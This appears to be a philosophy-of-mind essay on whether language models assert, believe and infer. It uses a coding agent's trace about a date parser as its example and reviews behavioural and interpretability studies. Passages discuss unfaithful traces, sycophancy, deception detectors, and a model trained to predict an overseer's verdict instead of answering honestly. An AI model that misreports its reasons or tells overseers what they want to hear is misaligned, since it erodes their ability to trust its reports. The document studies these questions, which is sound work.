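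The first step seems the weakest. A coding agent intervenes when it changes the parser, runs the tests and sees what happens, so training on such episodes gives it more than passive associations. Line 1 is a causal claim, so if Tiehen were right, the model could not understand the "because" in its own diagnosis. If a model regularly finds the one change that makes an unfamiliar program work, that is some evidence against Tiehen's view. Tiehen could reply that the model has only learned which edits tend to follow which complaints. Testing that reply would require faults unlike any in the training data.

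Step 4 is also open to dispute. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie communicates without intending anyone to recognise her intention. Tiehen accepts that his argument may fail if asserting something is only expressing a belief in it, because a speaker might express a belief without having the concept of belief.

We can deny that a model asserts line 4 and still explain in several ways why it seems to. The model may be speaking for someone else, as in Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she asks for in the shop. But it is hard to find anyone in the father's position here, since the developer has never seen the program and the user didn't know what was wrong with it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots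 unless we hold them responsible for what they say. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the exchange as make-believe from which we can still gain knowledge, somewhat as we do from scientific instruments.

Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", comparing them to children who are still learning to assert. Leighton similarly distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model corrects itself when a user objects, but on his view it doesn't treat what it said as a commitment it is accountable for. These intermediate positions fit line 4 better than a flat yes or no. They help little with line 1, which may not be addressed to anyone.

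### A trace without a reader

On Grice's account, line 1 can't be an assertion if the model writes it for nobody. Users can often open traces, and developers may have them monitored, but a trace can have a reader without the model intending to affect that reader. In Leighton's example, someone absentmindedly scribbles a note, "It's raining", and a passer-by can learn about the weather from it even if the writer did not mean to tell anyone anything.

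A commitment also seems to need someone who can hold the speaker to it. In a trace, this might be the model itself. If it later writes "Wait, does the parser really read the month first?", opens the file and withdraws the diagnosis, it has treated line 1 as a claim that needs defending.

Frege's notion of judgement may fit better. To judge is to accept a content as true, and to assert is to make that judgement public. If line 1 is more like thinking aloud, as Chalmers suggests traces are, it could express a judgement without being an assertion, and the arguments from sanctions and from theory of mind would not apply to it. Chalmers also says that traces are in a sense "pre-interpreted", because they already come as sentences. This helps us identify their content, but a sentence can look the same whether the writer judges it true, supposes it or copies it.

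Thinking aloud is useful as evidence partly because a person who believes she is alone has little reason to lie. That advantage disappears if a model writes its trace with a reader in mind. To test for this, an investigator could tell the model in some runs that its trace is private and in others that the user will read it. If line 1 changes, it probably does more than record a judgement.

### Moore's paradox

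In 1942, G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then says that she doesn't believe it.

The absurdity disappears when the speaker only supposes the content, which gives us a simple test for telling line 1 from line 2. It makes sense to write "Suppose the file came from the old system, though I don't believe it did", but not "The parser reads the month first, though I don't believe it does".

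In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues reported the first test of whether language models recognise the paradox. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each model read 200 statements by a fictional speaker called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and judged whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than harmless ones ("…, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("…, but it isn't"), as people do. Rewording the sentences did not make any of the families accept them more often.

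In one variation, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. As a check, the researchers also had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where "It's my turn" was not on the worksheet. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than as an ordinary assertion.

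| Sentence | Models reasoning first | Models answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Moore sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore sentence, nothing read aloud | −4 | +10 |

So the models do respond to the difference between asserting a sentence and merely uttering it. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether they work this out by thinking about the speaker. A listener who did so would consider each situation that Robin might be in and ask how likely she would be to say the sentence there:

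L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here s is a situation, u is what Robin says, P(s) is how probable s is before Robin speaks, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in s is to say u. A listener who hears u should rule out any situation in which the speaker would never say it.

For twelve situations, the researchers asked each model what Robin would say and, separately, which situation she might be in, given what she said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling stops her from believing it. For example, she has seen the safety report on a glass walkway but still expects the glass to break. Most of the models predicted that she would say it was not safe, which suggests that they predict what speakers say from their beliefs rather than their evidence. They ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it." But when told that Robin had said this, the same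 models answered that she was in that situation.

Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned first. Depending on the family, the models allowed 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own account, Robin would never say the sentence, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning. Their traces suggest that they used a different method. When Robin's sentence came without context, the models named Moore's paradox or stated a rule about sincere assertion in 70% of traces, and then rejected the sentence. No trace showed a model using Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert.

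The models were judging somebody else's sentences, so the study doesn't show whether they believe their own. It does weaken one possible test of belief, which is whether a model avoids sentences like "The parser reads the month first, though I don't believe it does." A model that has learned the rule would avoid that sentence whether or not it had any beliefs about the parser. Its answers to a range of questions to which the belief is relevant would be better evidence.

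### One hidden degree of belief

Someone who thinks rain is likely will say so, take an umbrella and accept a favourable bet on rain. If we know some of these responses, we can predict the others. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a test for language models.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and has to judge whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and has to judge whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and has to judge which of two groups had the higher average result.

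Nine models each answered sixteen prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability and two asked for a rougher estimate. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has a single degree of belief z in each case, and that its answers depend only on z and chance. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

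logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when logit(z) = −α/β, and that value of z is the model's threshold.

If the threshold is 1/3 and β is 2, a model with a degree of belief of 0.5 answers yes 80% of the time, and one with 0.2 answers yes 20% of the time. If β is 10, the first figure rises to 99.9%, so the model follows its threshold almost exactly.

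Twelve of the decisions test the same four thresholds in three different wordings. Take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. Its expected value is

2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1,

which is positive when z is above 1/3. A model that simply maximises its expected score should therefore treat the 2:1 bet exactly like an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. It should also do the same if missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient, because not screening then costs 2z on average and screening costs 1 − z. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 has a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The study used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

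Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. In others, they inferred z from the three probability estimates and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

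With the strongest models, the method also worked on wordings and domains that the researchers had not used to fit it. For example, fitting it to questions about werewolves and social science helped them predict decisions about kidneys. This is harder to explain if the models only have a separate habit for each kind of question.

Asking a capable model for a probability was a good way to measure z. For the best models, predictions based on this one answer beat chance by over 90% as much as predictions based on all the other answers together. The stated probability was a much poorer guide for weak models. These models also often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

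The sixteen answers came from separate prompts, each with its own reasoning, so this part of the study concerns what different runs of a model have in common. The branching experiment tested what a particular run adds. The researchers took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five independent pieces of reasoning about every case. They then continued each piece five separate times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

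In a further experiment, they tried to predict one answer from others that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually gave better predictions, but the others were still useful. So a model's instances seem to share much of their opinion of a case, which each reasoning trace then shifts. This result is consistent both with models forming beliefs while they reason and with models merely giving the number that best fits the text so far.

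Smolin and Wilder didn't test suppositions, but their method could be used to do so. An investigator could ask the model for the probability that the file came from the old system, and offer it bets on this, just before and just after line 2. If line 2 is only a supposition, the model's probability and betting choices shouldn't change much. Both should change after line 1 if the model has just formed a belief about the parser.

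### Studies that find incoherence

According to Smolin and Wilder, Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) found that models' stated beliefs are inconsistent with their actions, and Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. If beliefs have to be coherent, these findings count against attributing beliefs to models.

They conflict with the results above less directly than they seem to. Suppose a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 60% but refuses the 2:1 bet. The bet is worth 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the refusal is inconsistent with the stated probability. But if the model regularly accepts the bet when its degree of belief is above 70% and refuses when it is below, we can still predict its choices very well. One approach tests whether the model does what an ideally rational agent would do, and the other tests whether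 a single degree of belief explains what it does. People often fail the first test, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder also found that such mismatches are much rarer in the most capable models, so results from weaker models may not apply to them.

The rules of probability govern how beliefs fit together. For example, the probability that the parser is at fault and the probability that it isn't should add up to 1. Smolin and Wilder's test can't detect violations of these rules because it considers only one unknown in each case. A model could pass it for every patient and still give two mutually exclusive diseases probabilities that add up to more than 1. Their results therefore support attributing separate degrees of belief to a model much more strongly than attributing a coherent picture of the world to it.

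*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Khurram Yamin and colleagues, 2026) sets a different condition, that an agent's belief should contain all the information about the unknown that the agent uses in its decisions. If a model seems to consider two patients equally likely to be ill, but tends to screen the one who is ill, its choice must draw on something that the inferred belief leaves out. Despite the paper's title, Wilder, who supervises Yamin, reports in a blog post that strong models come close to meeting this condition in simple tasks. In his later study with Smolin, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5%, relative to how common the outcome was.

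### Predicting a belief and having one

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. A simple program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease and answer every prompt by comparing that risk with a threshold. Its answers would depend on a single number, so that number would predict them perfectly. The program would do better on the test than any language model, yet few people would say that it believed the patient was ill.

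Wilder agrees that predictability is not enough. He thinks we also need a standard of what a rational agent ought to believe and do, because otherwise we could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. But the risk calculator meets this standard too, within its narrow subject. It can't explain why the patient is at risk, detect that somebody has mixed up two files, or say what would follow if the patient were younger. A language model can do at least some of this, so the comparison with the calculator weakens the case for belief less than it first appears to. For an interpretationist, extending the test to such tasks would strengthen that case. A representationalist would also want to know whether something inside the model corresponds to z.

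### When every act is an utterance

With people, we often check what they say against what they do. If a colleague insists that a bridge is safe but always takes a longer route to avoid it, we doubt that she believes what she says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can't make this comparison in an ordinary conversation with a language model, because all the model does there is produce text. If it makes two incompatible statements, it is not obvious which, if either, is its real opinion.

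The same problem affects the decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study. A model "accepts" a bet by writing that it would recommend accepting it, and it neither wins nor loses anything. The study therefore compares different kinds of answer, not answers with actions. The comparison still has some value because an answer about screening does not simply restate a probability. But a model that had learned to write consistently about imaginary decisions would also pass this test.

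Smith and colleagues describe two further difficulties. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Changing the prompt to test a belief can also change the belief, or lead the model to play a role. If a user adds, "The file came from the old system", and the model then repeats this, it may have learned it from her, or it may be going along with her for the sake of the conversation, which is closer to supposing it.

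They suggest studying agents, which have more opportunities to act against what they say. The model in our example uses a command to edit a file. The command consists of tokens, just like line 1, but it changes the program, and the tests then pass or fail whatever else the model has written.

Editing the parser is good evidence that line 1 is more than wording. It is weaker evidence that line 1 expresses a belief, because people also act on assumptions they don't believe. A programmer who doesn't know where a fault is may change the parser first because that is quick to try. Philosophers sometimes call this attitude acceptance. To distinguish it from belief, an investigator could look at what the model does when it can't run the tests. If it accepted the diagnosis only to try it out, it should tell the user that the change may not work. If it reports without reservation that the parser was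 at fault, and gives a high probability when asked, it is treating the diagnosis as true.

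## Looking for attitudes inside the model

Anyone with access to a language model's weights can record every activation while the model writes line 1 ("The dates come out wrong because the parser reads the month first"), change some of them, and see whether the model still edits the parser. Nobody can do this to a programmer's brain. Interpretability researchers use this access to explain what models do, and they spend much of their time looking for activations that represent concepts, such as dates. Chalmers thinks they should also look for whole attitudes, such as the judgment that the parser reads the month first, and he calls this programme propositional interpretability.

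### Thought logging

The programme's central goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, automatically keeping a running list of a model's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. David Lewis suggested a form for such entries in 1974: Karl believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context.

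An invented log for the date program might begin like this:

| Entry | When | Attitude | Degree | Content | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the request | Goal | High | The program prints the right dates | No |
| 2 | Reading the code | Judgment | 0.97 | The parser reads the month first | Line 1, without the degree |
| 3 | Line 1 | Judgment | 0.85 | This is why the dates come out wrong | Line 1, without the degree |
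| 4 | Line 1 | Judgment | 0.10 | The display code is at fault | No |
| 5 | Line 2 | Supposition | – | The file came from the old system | Line 2 |
| 6 | Line 2 | Judgment | 0.20 | The file came from the old system | No |
| 7 | Line 3 | Intention | – | I fix the parser, then rerun the tests | Line 3 |
| 8 | Line 3 | Judgment | 0.90 | The tests will pass if the parser reads the day first | No |

Line 1 is worded as certain, but in the log the model assigns a 15% probability to other causes. Entries 5 and 6 have the same content, and only the log shows that the model rates its supposition as probably false.

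Chalmers would also like "reason logging", which links earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form. If a link ran from entry 3 to entry 7, line 4 ("I changed the parser because it was reading the month first") would state the reason the model acted on. If the only link to entry 7 ran from entry 8, the model would have changed the parser to make the tests pass, and line 4 would be wrong. "Mechanism logging" would add the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude.

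No log could list every attitude, because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes or the most significant ones, or letting researchers search for those they care about. He expects the work to take decades.

### How much of an entry each method can fill in

In January 2025, Chalmers assessed four existing methods, relying mostly on results from 2021 to 2024.

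| Method | Content | Attitude | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | One statement, chosen in advance | Researchers assume belief or knowledge | None |
| Probes | One proposition per probe, in the standard version | Belief-like, if changing the state changes what the model does | None, since a probe's confidence is not the model's |
| Sparse autoencoders | Concepts, with no list fixed in advance | Possibly, for example a unit for uncertainty | How active a concept is, which is not a degree of belief |
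| The trace | Whole propositions | Often put into words | Sometimes put into words |

Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. In the best-known case, from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By adjusting that layer, researchers could make the model say that the tower was in Rome and advise tourists to fly there.

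However, the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could answer in both directions, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief. Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) measure the "belief depth" of implanted facts by how robust they are and how far they generalise.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used probes to read the state of an Othello board from a model's activations. Because a probe can pick up a correlation that the model never uses, they also altered the activations. The model's moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence for a belief-like state about the tiles.

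It is less clear how to describe the content. Friedman and Duede (2026) note in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that sorting the squares by colour gives very different results from sorting them by whose turn it is. A researcher who considered only colour might have missed how the model represents the board. Probes also require the researcher to know the truth about each case, which is easy for a board game but often impossible elsewhere.

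Researchers who use sparse autoencoders don't have to choose a proposition in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a middle layer in which nearly every unit is zero. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Only around 100 units were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes to other bridges. When the researchers amplified that unit, Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively.

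A list of active units would record only concepts. If the units for "parser" and "month" were active during line 1, we would still not know what the model was representing about the parser, or whether it was judging that to be true or only supposing it. Circuit tracing, a related technique from 2025, replaces parts of the model with simpler components and maps how one feature activates another. This could help with mechanism logging, but finding that two features are connected does not by itself show that two attitudes are.

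The trace may be unreliable, and it can serve as a log only for models that reason in writing. Researchers could get other models to write out some thoughts, but that text would play no part in how the models reached their answers, so there would be even less reason to trust it.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Suppose that a probe finds a state that seems to track whether a sentence is true. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for calling such a state a belief, which Friedman and Duede summarise roughly as follows:

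- **Accuracy:** the state is generally right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the model's states of this kind fit together logically.
- **Uniformity:** the state works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in producing its output.

We can apply these standards to a truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. They trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, using affirmative statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". Levinstein and Herrmann found that it did not generalise to statements containing "not". Friedman and Duede conclude that whatever the classifier detected was not general enough to meet Accuracy. It seems to fail Coherence as well, because a model that believes a statement should reject its negation.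 The classifier's success could not have established Use, because a classifier only reads activations.

Later work suggests why negation caused trouble. According to Bürger and colleagues, models represent truth along two directions, a general one (g) and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated (h). Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Roughly, the part of the activations that concerns truth is then

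τg + τph.

For affirmative sentences this is τ(g + h), so a classifier trained only on these learns to look along g + h. A true negated sentence gives g − h, and its score along the learned direction is

(g + h) · (g − h) = |g|² − |h|².

If h and g are the same length, the score is zero and the classifier does no better than chance. If h is longer, the classifier labels true negated sentences as false. A probe that uses only g avoids this problem.

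Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) had more success. In sufficiently large models, they found a direction that separated true from false statements across several datasets, and they could make a model treat a false statement as true by intervening on it. Friedman and Duede think this supports Accuracy and Uniformity, but they cite Goldstein and Levinstein's view that the evidence on Use remains unclear. The interventions show that the direction affects how a model classifies statements, but Use seems to require more, for example that changing the state behind line 1 would also change which file the model edits. As of May 2026, Friedman and Duede saw no consensus on whether models of this kind have beliefs.

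They also point out that a truth probe might track something that usually accompanies truth, such as being reasonable or widely believed by experts. Line 1 is a very common diagnosis, so a probe that tracked what programmers tend to believe would label it true even if this parser read the day first.

### Why goals are harder to find

Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which sentences are true and can assume that a capable model mostly distinguishes them from false ones. They have no comparable list of the model's goals. They could put a goal in the prompt, such as repairing the dates, but a probe trained on such prompts might detect only that the prompt mentions dates.

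Goals are harder to find than beliefs because they have a different direction of fit. A belief that the program prints the right dates should be present when it does and absent when it doesn't. We can't find a goal with the same content by looking for a state that matches the facts, because the goal should be present while the program still prints the wrong dates. We have to look at what the state makes the model do, which also depends on what the model believes.

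Autoencoder units are easy to misinterpret. One unit in the 2024 autoencoder was active when Claude was being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that this could mean Claude had the goal of flattering the user, but that one can also be sycophantic without that goal, or even without the concept of sycophancy. The unit might correspond to a habit.

Friedman and Duede discuss a list of typical marks of desire that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take from another philosopher. Someone who desires something tends to act in ways she thinks will bring it about, to be pleased when it seems to be true, to attend to reasons for it, and to notice relevant information. Most of these tendencies show up over time and in different circumstances, so one recording of the activations would reveal little about them. Intentions also commit the agent to a course of action, so finding one would require showing that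 the state lasts and resists reconsideration.

### Words that the model is ready to use

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a way to read some of what a model is working with before it writes anything down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations h at one position affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

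J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying a new activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say when it has that activation, rather than what happens to follow in one particular text.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it read some faulty code, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. In another test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new step in 70% of cases for Sonnet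 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to represent the spider first and then work out the number of legs from it. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This is evidence against the worry that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

The researchers also tested whether these directions had a special role. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept and split it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed.

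These are some of the best results so far on whether unspoken contents guide a model's reasoning, but they are less informative about attitudes. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". The model was not judging anything about oranges, so a word can appear in the lens without being part of a belief. The lens also showed "imagine" and "thinking", which might be traces of the attitude. But the lens produces only a list of words, which doesn't show that "imagine" goes with "orange".

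A further experiment shows why it can be hard to record a model's belief in a single log entry. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it read the question. When asked to name the language, it said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it chose Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model's answers suggest that it believed the passage was in French, but its continuation suggests otherwise. A representationalist could say that the model had two states that normally agree, and that it uses only one of them to answer questions.

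Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. It could show "parser" and "month" during line 1, but not that the parser reads the month first. When they exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in 192 trials, the model gave the answer that matched the replacement in only 76, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps between numbers worked least often, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because the directions for number words don't match how it represents numbers.

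Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped to develop the global workspace theory behind it. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once through a "global workspace". In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but point out that the model lacks a body and lasting memories of what happens to it. The collection also contains a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on a model with public weights.

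Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious in the same collection. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't, but are not convinced that these form a single stream. For example, the representations used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. If so, the model might meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of Use within each area but not their standard of Coherence across areas. They also note that the lens has separate directions for "dog", "DOG" and "chien", but may have none for a dog that is acting or a dog that is being acted upon. A log would need something like this to distinguish the parser calling the display code from the display code calling the parser.

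### Measuring which answer dominates

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues come closer to measuring strength in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (February 2026). They gave a model prompts that contradicted what it knew, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They let the model reason before it answered and measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in its activations as it reasoned.

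To do this, they took the activations from one point in the reasoning and inserted them in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, that point scored 1 for Paris, and 0 otherwise. The "belief dominance" of Paris is its average score over many positions and layers. Subtracting New York's dominance from that of Paris gives a number between −1 and 1, which is positive when the true answer, Paris, has the higher average. The table gives median results for 300 factual questions per model.

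| What the prompt did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Only asked the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentioned the false answer in another connection | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Claimed that the false answer was true | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributed the claim to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Told the model to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

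Merely mentioning the false answer had much less effect than claiming it was true, so the measure picks up more than which words are in the prompt. The models also responded to the reliability of the source, as a believer should. When the researchers added activations for the answer that a model had not chosen, the model shifted towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. But they counted any shift towards it, even if the final answer stayed the same, so chance would give 50%.

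The researchers then tested whether the models could report these states. They gave each model 30 examples labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new cases. On factual questions, Gemma scored 42% to 48% and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing, but on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun Llama scored barely above chance. When the researchers inserted activations for the false answer without changing the text, Gemma labelled that answer as highly dominant in 47% of factual cases, up from 17% without the insertion. This is some evidence that Gemma's reports depend on its internal state, although they are far from accurate.

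Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input. This definition is lenient, because nobody can believe a concept such as "Paris". The researchers supply the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, because they know which question they asked. A second doubt is that the measure may reflect the answer the model is preparing to give, whether or not the model believes it. Gemma's score fell furthest when it was told to treat the customer as authoritative (last row of the table), and a person given the same instruction might write "New York" without believing that it is the capital of France.

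### Objections to keeping a log

A log might contain the same entry for two models, "judges, to degree 0.85, that the parser is at fault", although one worked through the code and the other remembered similar complaints. They would behave alike here but differently on a program with another fault. Someone deciding whether to trust the models would need to know how they differ, and the entry leaves that out. Chalmers grants that a description of the algorithm will often predict better than a list of attitudes, but values the list for what it explains. Adding mechanism logging would distinguish the two models, though, because it would record how each reached its judgment. The objection seems to me to show that an entry alone is a poor basis for predictions about unfamiliar cases, as a person's judgment would be if we didn't know their reasons.

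Models may also not store anything in units that correspond to propositions. Chalmers allows for this, and suggests that a log may need new notation for contents that no sentence expresses well. New notation may be enough for a log that only describes the model, but reason logging links one attitude to another as if each had its own effects. If the model's representation of the program is more like a map, we may be able to say that the map as a whole led to the edit, but not that the attitude in entry 3 did and the one in entry 2 didn't.

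Friedman and Duede argue that the internal evidence may not show which attitude it is evidence of. A model might merely accept the diagnosis in line 1 as something to act on, without believing it. Acceptance would influence the model's output, could occur on many subjects, and has to be fairly coherent, so a state could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests and still not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by saying that belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, and conclude that researchers should start with behaviour in many different settings.

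Looking inside the model can still be useful, and Friedman and Duede don't claim otherwise. An investigator could tell the model in some runs that a wrong edit is easy to undo and in others that it would destroy the user's records. She would then record both the edit and the state that seems to represent the fault in the parser. If higher stakes make the model hold back while the state stays the same, the state looks like a belief. If the state weakens although the evidence hasn't changed, it looks more like acceptance. The investigator needs the model's behaviour to interpret the state, but behaviour alone would not show whether the state had weakened.

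Finally, there are formal limits on getting a model to tell us what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an answer y to a question about Y as honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable:

Pr(Y = y | what it observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what it observes), for every possible answer ŷ,

where the probabilities are the agent's own. Suppose that developers train a model to say whether code is correct, and reward it for agreeing with an engineer. It could learn to give its own best judgment or to predict the engineer's verdict. As long as the engineer is right, both policies earn the same reward. They come apart when a fault is too subtle for her to notice.

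Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that does as well as possible will predict her verdict instead of answering honestly. If she makes none during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that predicts her verdict, provided that the training doesn't favour one fully capable model over another. The second result shows only that rewarding behaviour can't rule out such a model, not that one is likely. The proofs also assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables.

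The theorem does not cover training that uses internal evidence, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Such training could run into a similar problem, however. Researchers can label a sentence as true only if they can check it, and a probe for what people would call true fits those labels just as well as a probe for what the model believes. Researchers can avoid this problem for line 1 by running the parser on 03/04 and seeing which number it takes for the month.

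## Testing whether the steps are inferences

Someone who thinks "The street is wet" and then "It has been raining" has probably inferred the second thought from the first. If she thinks "The street is wet" and then "I must ring my sister", one thought has merely followed another. We can't tell which has happened from words like "so" and "because" in a trace, since a model can learn by imitation where such words usually go.

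Line 1 can only be the conclusion of an inference if it has premises. Suppose that the model wrote three other sentences just before it:

- Step A: "03/04 should come out as 3 April."
- Step B: "The parser stores the first number as the month."
- Step C: "On its own, the parser turns 03/04 into 4 March."
- Line 1: "The dates come out wrong because the parser reads the month first."

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

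Frege wrote that to infer is to make a judgement because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Valaris explains in *What Reasoning Might Be* that Paul Boghossian adapted this definition in 2014 to allow for false premises and bad arguments. On Boghossian's version, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this requirement the taking condition.

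The condition excludes some things that psychologists call inferences. For example, people judge each other's emotions from faces, often without knowing which cues they are using. Valaris thinks it is right to exclude these judgements. We can criticise someone who infers badly for being hasty or biased, whereas misreading a face is more like suffering a perceptual illusion.

He adds that taking one thing to support another must itself be something that can be justified or unjustified. In his example, Tom believes that a demon marks people with spots and that they die soon afterwards. He sees such spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are a sign of advanced disease, so they support Tom's conclusion, but he isn't justified in taking them to support it. Similarly, line 1 might be unjustified even though step B supports it, if the model connects the two only because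 complaints about dates often end with someone blaming a parser.

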